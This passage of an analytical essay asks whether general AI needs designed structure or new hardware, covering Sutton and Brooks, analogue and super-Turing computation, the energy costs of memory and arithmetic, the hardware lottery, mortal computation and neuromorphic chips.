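Some neuroscientists are still interested in building structure into AI. In *NeuroAI and Beyond*, a report of a 2025 workshop, Fellous, Cauwenberghs and colleagues (2026) ask whether AI should start with basic concepts of space, time, quantity and relations. They raise the question because infants learn language from much less data than AI models do. They leave it open, and the report does not compare systems with and without such concepts.

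The roboticist Rodney Brooks replied to Sutton within about a week, in *A Better Lesson*. His main objection was that human ingenuity had only moved to other parts of the work. For example, people design convolutional networks to recognise an object anywhere in an image. Making a network learn this for itself would multiply the amount of training needed. People also choose the rest of the network's design, plan its training and label its data. The 2023 exercises with made-up words are a good example, since their designers thought carefully about what the network would practise.

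Brooks also gave the example of colour constancy, a useful ability that lets people see a stop sign as red in almost any light. A network for self-driving cars lacked this ability and misclassified a stop sign with pieces of tape on it as a speed-limit sign, which is white. He thought no person would make this error, and that building in colour constancy would be no more of a cheat than preparing millions of images to teach it.

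Sutton and Brooks disagree less about the facts than it appears. Like Brooks, Sutton mentions convolution, as one of the few ideas that modern vision networks still build in. Brooks is right that every successful system has involved human design. But this doesn't show that the design must contain knowledge of a particular task, and convolution contains very little such knowledge.

Language models are a mixed case. They use enormous computing power and general learning methods, as Sutton recommended, but they learn from text that people wrote. In a 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, Sutton criticised them for imitating people instead of learning from the results of their own actions. He expected systems that learn from experience to overtake them, which would make language models another example of the bitter lesson. Companies have since made reinforcement learning on mathematics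 and programming a large part of training, which gives the models some experience of their own. But they still start from human text, and their weights normally stay fixed after release.

### Knowledge of a subject and general methods

Designed structure can be domain-specific or general. *Domain-specific structure* contains knowledge of a particular subject, such as NVSA's four rules for Raven's puzzles. *General structure*, such as search, memory, attention and checking, helps with many subjects and contains no facts about any of them.

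Sutton rejects domain-specific structure but relies on search, a general structure that people design. Brooks mainly defends structure for one domain, vision. Fodor and Pylyshyn defend symbols, which are general because the same rules for combining them work for any subject. Marcus wants both kinds of structure. His hybrid architecture and methods of reasoning are general, but the large store of knowledge he wants is domain-specific if people have to write it.

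The cases differ in which kind they use and in what happened to it later:

| System | What people designed | What the network learned | What happened later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spaun | Modules, action rules and number vectors (mostly domain-specific) | Mainly vision | The larger version could follow instructions, but only with operations its designers supplied |
| Tianjic's bicycle | Five states and the transitions between them (domain-specific) | Perception, and balance by imitation | The team programmed its next robot for a new game |
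| NVSA | Rules for the puzzles (domain-specific) and vector binding (general) | Vision | GPT-4 scored 89% on such puzzles without those rules |
| AlphaGo Zero | Rules of Go (domain-specific) and search (general) | Judging moves and positions | The network absorbed much of the search's skill but still played far better with it |
| Google's olympiad systems | Search and a proof checker (general), with deduction rules for geometry (domain-specific) | Choosing promising steps | A language model did as well a year later by reasoning in plain language |
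| Claude proving Fermat's Last Theorem | A proof checker and a shared map of theorems (general) | Writing definitions and proofs | Earlier attempts without the shared map had failed |
| GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3 | A better record of the game so far (general) | Working out rules and making plans | GPT-6.2 Astra scored higher without it, but higher still with it |

Domain-specific structure was of little use outside the tasks its designers built it for, which is a serious weakness in a route to general AI. The comparison with today's language models isn't controlled, because Spaun, the bicycle and NVSA were also much smaller. But a larger vision network would not have given NVSA new rules.

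General structure has lasted better, although networks have taken over some of it. Search is the clearest example, since the language models of 2025 did much of it in their written reasoning. Designed search can still help, but systems can now consider alternatives without it.

Memory is harder to replace. A model with fixed weights can use Monday's discoveries on Tuesday only if something records them. Fellous and colleagues say that language models lack long-term memory, and that attempts to let them keep learning have damaged their existing knowledge. External files are a practical workaround, and today's systems depend on them for long projects. If researchers solve continual learning, models might need such files only to supplement their own memory, as people use notebooks.

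A designed checker is useful because it does not depend on the model it checks. A more capable model will make fewer mistakes, but it still cannot provide an independent check on itself. This is a good reason to keep designed checkers even after general AI arrives. But general intelligence does not require them, since people reason about most subjects without them.

Attention complicates the question because people designed it, but it is part of the network. If attention counts as designed structure, every transformer is already a hybrid, and the claim that general AI needs such structure becomes much easier to accept. But that claim then gives little support to the engineers and researchers who want to add rules. They argue that a network needs explicit symbols or knowledge it could not learn for itself, and the progress of language models since 2023 has made that much less likely.

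## Whether general AI needs new hardware

General AI needs new hardware if ordinary computers cannot run it at all, or cannot run it fast and cheaply enough to be useful. Hardware can also matter without being necessary, because researchers tend to pursue ideas that run well on the chips they have.

### Why no digital chip can be necessary in principle

A machine of the kind Alan Turing described in 1936 can carry out any step-by-step procedure, given enough time and memory. This leads to a short argument about digital chips:

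1. At any moment, a digital chip holds a finite list of 0s and 1s.
2. Fixed rules determine the next list from the current one and any incoming signals.
3. An ordinary computer with enough memory can store the list and apply the rules.
4. Given the same inputs and enough time, it will produce the same outputs.

If a program on a new digital chip were generally intelligent, an ordinary computer could produce the same behaviour, however slowly. Two of the cases confirm this. IBM's Compass simulator produced the same spikes as TrueNorth, and the neural networks used on Tianjic's bicycle behaved the same when run on a GPU.

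Fellous and colleagues hypothesise a different kind of hardware requirement, that general intelligence needs a body, because the only agents everyone agrees are intelligent have one. But those agents are also all made of living cells, so the same reasoning would rule out every machine. Fellous and colleagues also count simulated bodies, and GPUs can simulate a body and its surroundings, so their hypothesis doesn't imply a need for new hardware.

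### Analogue computers and endless digits

The argument above does not apply to analogue computers. They represent numbers with physical quantities such as voltages, which vary continuously, so their state is not a list of 0s and 1s.

Siegelmann (1995), in *Computation Beyond the Turing Limit*, argued that such machines could do more than any Turing machine. The argument concerns a neural network whose weights can be any real numbers, including ones with endless digits that follow no rule. A network can read off a weight's binary digits by repeated doubling. Take 0.101 in binary, which is 0.625:

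- Doubling 0.625 gives 1.25, so the first digit is 1, with 0.25 left over.
- Doubling 0.25 gives 0.5, so the second digit is 0.
- Doubling 0.5 gives 1.0, so the third digit is 1.

Now suppose a weight's hundredth digit is 1 if the hundredth possible computer program eventually stops and 0 if it runs forever, and likewise for every other digit. Turing proved that no procedure can work out all of these digits, but a network that already had the weight could read off any of them. What a network can compute therefore depends on its weights, as *A Survey on Analog Models of Computation* (2018) sets out:

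| Weights allowed | What the network can compute |
|---|---|
| Whole numbers | What a machine with a fixed number of states can |
| Fractions | What a Turing machine can |
| Any real numbers | More than a Turing machine can |

The difficulty is obtaining the special weight. The mathematician Martin Davis, in *Precision and Turing-computability* (2002), objected that the weights are in effect inputs, so Siegelmann gets arbitrary outputs only by allowing arbitrary inputs. This seems right, because an engineer would have to work out the weight's digits in order to set it, and would then not need the network.

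Siegelmann points out that a run of 50 steps needs only about the first 50 binary digits. But an ordinary computer could store those digits and do the same calculation. The required precision also soon becomes impossible for a physical device. Fifty binary digits mean an accuracy of about one part in 10<sup>15</sup>, and a thousand mean about one part in 10<sup>301</sup>.

*Super-Turing Computation*, from Siegelmann's group, describes a version in which no neuron handles the exact number. Instead, the network tosses a biased coin whose probability of landing heads contains the endless digits. The problem remains, because each further binary digit takes about four times as many tosses to estimate, and the bias has to stay exactly constant throughout.

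Ulmann, Bournez and colleagues (2026), in *Analog and hybrid computing in the 21st century*, attribute the apparent extra power of analogue computers to physically unrealistic assumptions. They explain that an analogue computer that has to withstand small disturbances can compute exactly what a Turing machine can. They also reject the opposite view, that analogue computers are just imprecise digital ones and therefore weaker.

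Noise can further reduce what a machine can compute. *A Survey on Continuous Time Computations* (2009) describes a proof by Maass and Orponen that a limited amount of noise reduces many analogue models to *finite automata*, machines with a fixed number of states, such as a turnstile that is either locked or open. Noise makes neighbouring voltages indistinguishable, so only a limited number remain distinct. Every real digital computer is also a finite automaton, though an enormous one, because its memory is limited. A noisy chip can therefore still be useful, but the noise does not let it compute anything an ordinary computer cannot.

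Living neurons are the hardest case, because nobody has a complete mathematical description of one. If their chemistry follows laws that a computer can approximate, a computer could in principle reproduce what they do. No experiment with cultured neurons has yet produced behaviour that suggests a computer could not.

### Speed

The argument from Turing machines depends on an ordinary computer having unlimited time, which a robot does not have. The brain simulation in Modha's 2014 post took 25 minutes for each second of brain activity. An AI that slow could still prove theorems but could not control a robot well enough to catch a falling cup.

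Engineers cannot simply run processors faster. Ulmann and colleagues note that clock speeds have stayed at a few gigahertz for two decades, because doubling the speed more than doubles the power use and a small chip cannot easily get rid of the heat. Analogue computers have an advantage here because all their parts work at once, with no stored instructions to read. Some single-chip versions can solve a set of linked differential equations in microseconds.

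That makes them fast, but it doesn't show that they escape the limits on other computers. On paper, rescaling time can make the solution of a differential equation finish sooner. Ulmann and colleagues therefore measure the length of the path that the solution traces, which rescaling does not change. By this measure, standard analogue computers can solve the same problems as Turing machines in *polynomial time*, meaning that the work grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size. Most researchers expect quantum computers to solve a few problems in polynomial time that Turing machines cannot, such as factoring large numbers.

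But two machines can be equivalent in this sense even if one is a million times faster, so the mathematics can't show whether a GPU would be fast or cheap enough for general AI.

### Why moving data takes more energy than arithmetic

To send a bit along a wire, a chip has to charge the wire, and a longer wire takes more charge. A number from a separate memory chip has to travel much further than the signals inside an arithmetic circuit. *Data Gravity and the Energy Limits of Computation* (2026) and *LLM Inference in a Flash!* (2026) give typical figures for chips made with 7-nanometre technology, in picojoules (trillionths of a joule):

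| Operation | Energy (pJ) |
|---|---|
| Add two 32-bit whole numbers | 0.03 |
| Fetch and handle the instruction for that addition on an ordinary processor | about 13 |
| One 32-bit floating-point operation | 1.31 |
| Read 64 bits from high-bandwidth memory, the kind beside a large GPU | 250–450 |
| Read 64 bits from ordinary separate memory | about 1,300 |

Reading a number from ordinary memory takes about 1,000 times as much energy as a floating-point operation. As chips shrank from 45 to 7 nanometres, the energy needed for arithmetic fell to about a third, but reading this type of memory still took almost as much as before. Estimates vary a lot. *Limits to the Energy Efficiency of CMOS Microprocessors* (2023) gives about 5 picojoules per bit for separate memory, while the range in *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models* (2026) works out at 20 to 40. On any of these figures,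 moving the data takes far more energy than the arithmetic.

An ordinary processor uses over 400 times as much energy to handle an add instruction as to do the addition itself. GPUs reduce the energy used per addition by applying one instruction to many numbers at once.

*TokenJoule* (2026) reports that an operation on a GPU's vector units uses about 18 times as much energy as one on its matrix units. Neuro-symbolic programs such as NVSA do much of their symbolic work as vector arithmetic, so running them on a GPU takes a lot of energy.

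Putting the arithmetic in or near the memory shortens the distance data travels. In an example from *Data Gravity and the Energy Limits of Computation*, this reduces the energy from 3,010 picojoules to 170. But the chip still has to read the memory. In *Sangam* (2025), a design that attaches processors to memory chips, reading the data takes most of the energy, and computation and communication together take about 5 to 20%.

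### The brain's 20 watts

Modha estimated that running the 2014 brain simulation in real time would take 12 gigawatts, 600 million times the power a brain uses. The estimate assumes that power rises in proportion to speed.

This figure is a poor measure of how much energy intelligence needs, because it measures the energy needed to imitate one kind of machine on another. The brain is also inefficient when it does a processor's work. If a person takes five minutes to multiply two nine-digit numbers by hand, their brain uses 6,000 joules at 20 watts. A processor needs a few tens of picojoules, about a hundred trillion times less. This gap shows that brains are bad at doing what processors do, not that they are bad at thinking.

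Nobody knows how much of the simulated activity is needed for intelligence, and a simulation running on 12 gigawatts would not necessarily be intelligent. The simulation used fairly simple model neurons, and scientists have not mapped all the connections in a human brain. Fellous and colleagues estimate that a model based on such a map is at least 20 years away.

A better comparison is the energy needed for useful work. A brain uses 72,000 joules in an hour. With that energy, NorthPole could produce more than 70,000 tokens from a model with 8 billion parameters, at about one joule per token. That is much more than a person could write in an hour, but a model of that size cannot do most of what a person can, so the comparison does not show that it thinks more efficiently. A fair test would compare the energy a person and an AI use to do the same work equally well, including the energy for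 training.

### Energy per token

Chips can be compared more directly on language models, although the results depend heavily on the conditions. *The Immutable Tensor Architecture* (2025) starts with a model with 7 billion 16-bit parameters. To generate one token, a chip has to read all 14 gigabytes of weights. At 20 picojoules per bit, this takes 2.24 joules, which the paper calls an energy floor.

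It is a floor only for that set-up. Developers can store the weights at lower precision, use more efficient memory, or read each weight once and apply it to many users' requests. With the figures above for high-bandwidth memory, the energy for reading the weights becomes:

| Memory and precision | Joules per token, one user | Joules per token, 28 users together |
|---|---|---|
| Low-power memory, 16-bit weights | 2.24 | 0.08 |
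| Low-power memory, 4-bit weights | 0.56 | 0.02 |
| High-bandwidth memory, 16-bit weights | 0.44–0.79 | 0.016–0.028 |
| High-bandwidth memory, 4-bit weights | 0.11–0.20 | 0.004–0.007 |

These figures leave out the arithmetic, the memory of each conversation and the power a chip draws while it waits. *TokenJoule* models the total as

$$E = \sum_i N_i e_i + P_{\text{static}}\,T$$

where $N_i$ is the amount of each kind of activity, $e_i$ its energy cost, $P_{\text{static}}$ the power the chip draws whether or not it is busy, and $T$ the time.

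The last term can dominate. In the Loihi 2 experiments, an H100 GPU used 6.8 joules per token to run a transformer with 370 million parameters for a single user. Reading that model's weights at 16 bits should take about 0.04 joules, less than 1% of the total. Much of the rest presumably went to keeping a large, underused chip switched on.

At this size, the Loihi 2 chips used about half as much energy per token as a small GPU board running different models. NorthPole's figure of about one joule is for a model nearly the same size as the one in the table, but it includes the servers. It is therefore not comparable to the table's 0.02 joules, which covers only reading the weights.

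There is no measured comparison of a current GPU and a specialised chip running the same model with equal accuracy, number of users and response time. Without one, the evidence supports a saving for small models that must answer quickly, but is much weaker for a data centre serving thousands of people.

### The hardware lottery

New hardware might bring general AI sooner even if it saved no energy on today's models. Hooker (2020), in *The Hardware Lottery*, argues that research ideas often win because they suit the available hardware and software, not because they are better than the alternatives.

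Neural networks are Hooker's main example. Researchers had most of the necessary algorithms by the end of the 1980s, but ordinary processors were badly suited to multiplying large matrices, and many special machines of that period were built for logic programming. Researchers later began training networks on GPUs. In 2012, a Google team used 16,000 processor cores to recognise cats. A year later, another team performed the same task with two cores and four GPUs.

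Hooker warns that the same thing could now happen to the successors of today's networks. *Capsule networks*, which are designed to represent how the parts of an object fit together, run reasonably well on ordinary processors but badly on GPUs. When Hooker wrote, developing a new chip typically took two to three years and cost $30 million to $80 million, so few companies would build one for an unproven idea. *Beyond Moore's Law* (2025) raises a similar concern that chips optimised for transformers could hold back other ways of generating text.

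Hooker is right that the success of transformers on GPUs does not prove they are the best possible design. But the same argument could be made for every unsuccessful idea, good or bad. Hooker acknowledges that it is hard to know how an idea would have done on different hardware.

Researchers can partly test whether new hardware is needed by comparing methods in small experiments, where a GPU can run even a network that suits it poorly, though slowly. If spiking networks could learn from far less data, for example, some of that advantage should show up there. Small experiments could miss methods that become impressive only at large scale, as deep networks did, but they are still a better guide than hoping a new chip will reveal an advantage nobody has seen.

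Hooker also thought that reaching human-level intelligence with ever-larger networks might be too expensive, and compared the attempt to building a ladder to the moon. That concern was reasonable in 2020, but progress since then makes it look much weaker.

### Machines that cannot copy what they learn

Computers normally keep software separate from hardware, so the same weights work on any suitable machine. In 2022, Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, made the more radical proposal of giving up this separation to save energy. Under this approach, called *mortal computation*, what a machine has learned "dies with the hardware", as *Consciousness qua Mortal Computation* (2024) quotes him.

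The saving comes from using a device's physics to do the calculation instead of simulating it with digital circuits. The drawback, as *A Review of Neuroscience-Inspired Machine Learning* (2024) explains, is that no two devices are manufactured exactly alike. Suppose a network needs a weight of 0.50, and one device conducts 25% more than its setting. Training will settle on 0.40, because 0.40 × 1.25 = 0.50. If an engineer copies that setting to a device that conducts 20% too little, the weight becomes 0.32. With millions of such errors, the copied network may not work.

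Digital models can also pool what they learn. Developers can train a thousand copies on different data, average the changes to their weights, and give the result to every copy. Mortal machines would have to teach one another by example. A token carries at most about 17 bits, while the weights of a 7-billion-parameter model take up 112 billion bits at 16 bits each. Sending that many bits as text would take more than six billion tokens. (Much of what the weights store is probably redundant, so teaching might need far fewer.)

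A simple calculation shows when mortality would be worth it. Let $T$ be the energy for training one digital model, which $N$ devices share. Over its life, each digital device uses energy $E$ to run the model, whereas a mortal device uses a smaller amount $e$ but first needs its own training, which takes $t$. The mortal devices save energy overall if

$$t < (E - e) + \frac{T}{N}.$$

With millions of devices, $T/N$ may be small, so each device has to use less energy to learn than it later saves. If a mortal chip used 1 watt instead of 20 and ran continuously for five years, it would save about 830 kilowatt-hours. A human brain uses about 3,500 kilowatt-hours in its first 20 years, although it also does useful things in that time. A mortal machine that needed a long general education could easily use more energy learning than it later saved.

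Losing the ability to copy a trained model would be especially serious for general AI. The Claude agents that proved Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean were dozens of copies of one trained model. Mortal hardware could not have supplied them, because what one device learns cannot be copied to another. Cultured neurons already have this limitation. One compromise would be to copy a shared digital model onto each device and let only a small part of it adapt to that device, which would keep most of the benefit of copying.

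### What neuromorphic engineers hope for

Fellous and colleagues argue for brain-inspired hardware mainly on the grounds of efficiency and continual learning. They say language models use so much power partly because digital computers simulate them, whereas a brain's physical processes do the computing directly. GPUs are also inefficient when most values in a network are zero. One of their hopes for 20 or more years from now is an AI supercomputer that runs on less than a kilowatt.

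They are frank about the obstacles, and Shankar and colleagues list several of the same ones:

- *Memory.* Most neuromorphic chips use fast on-chip memory, which costs over 20 times as much per bit as ordinary separate memory. Circuit designs for connecting a chip to the cheaper kind are proprietary and too expensive for many universities.
- *Timing.* Spikes arrive at unpredictable moments, but ordinary memory works best when a chip reads it in a predictable order. Updating a network one layer at a time, as conventional chips do, may therefore remain the better compromise.
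- *Training and theory.* Spiking networks are harder to train, and the field has few mathematical guarantees about what its methods can achieve.
- *Software.* Each chip tends to need its own tools, while most AI developers use software built for NVIDIA's GPUs.
- *Benchmarks.* Without agreed tests, teams compare different networks on different chips, which is why so many published energy ratios are hard to interpret.

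Oliver Rhodes told Scallan that keeping data close to the processor saves a lot of energy but restricts which algorithms the machine can run. That could be a particular problem for general AI, because nobody yet knows which algorithms it will need.

Tobi Delbruck, who builds neuromorphic sensors, wrote in the same report by Fellous and colleagues that "slavishly imitating the brain was holding us back". Delbruck expects the useful idea of skipping unnecessary work to spread through mass-produced chips for phones, wearable devices and robots. Jason Eshraghian, another contributor, still hopes to "crack the hardware lottery" so that good theories of learning survive even if they run badly on GPUs.

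Robots are the most likely early use. In *WRC2026*, 魏溶 (2026) reports on a panel at the World Robot Conference in August, where Alois Knoll of the Technical University of Munich asked whether the world could afford the electricity for 1 to 10 billion humanoid robots. Li Zhaoshi of the chip company MetaX thought neuromorphic chips would suit simple movements and touch sensors, which produce no signal most of the time, but expected complex reasoning to stay on conventional digital chips. Yang Yuxin of Black Sesame, another chip company, predicted acceptable hardware within three to five years, but fuller commercial use only in five to eight, because the software would take longer.

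If the panel is right, neuromorphic chips would handle the parts of a robot that have least to do with general intelligence. They would also have to compete with better digital chips. *Hardware Acceleration of Vision-Language-Action Models with Weight Precision Rising over the Flow Steps* (2026) presents a digital design that would run a robot-control model 50 times a second on 3.9 watts, including memory. Ten billion such chips would draw 39 gigawatts, only about three times Modha's estimate of the power needed to simulate a single brain.

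### What the hardware changed

| Hardware | Could an ordinary computer produce the same results? | Effect on cost | Effect on what researchers tried |
|---|---|---|---|
| TrueNorth | Yes, as Compass showed | Very low power, but less accurate on several tests | New ways to train networks with very coarse weights |
| Tianjic | Yes; the bicycle's networks also ran on a GPU | Less energy for small networks | More work on mixing ANNs and SNNs |
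| NorthPole | Yes | Fast, efficient answers from small models | Little change; it runs existing kinds of network |
| Loihi 2 | Yes | Savings on a small language model, with unequal comparisons | Language models without matrix multiplication; learning on the chip |
| CogSys and REASON | Yes; GPUs already ran the programs | Large savings in simulation | Little so far; both designs followed existing programs |
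| Peking University's chip | Yes, to any practical precision | Much faster on one task, partly in simulation | Using a memory defect to help solve equations |
| Living neurons | Probably, but nobody has a complete model | Slow to train and hard to copy | Experiments on how living cells learn |
| GPUs | Yes | Made large neural networks affordable | Moved most AI research to deep learning |

GPUs are the one clear case in which different hardware brought more general AI sooner. They made it practical to try an existing method at a useful scale, although they could compute nothing that earlier processors couldn't. The market for computer games had already funded much of their development, and they were flexible enough for researchers to keep changing their neural networks.

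For neuromorphic chips to repeat this, researchers would need a method that learns better than transformers but that GPUs cannot run at a useful size. None of the neuromorphic projects in the table has produced such a method.
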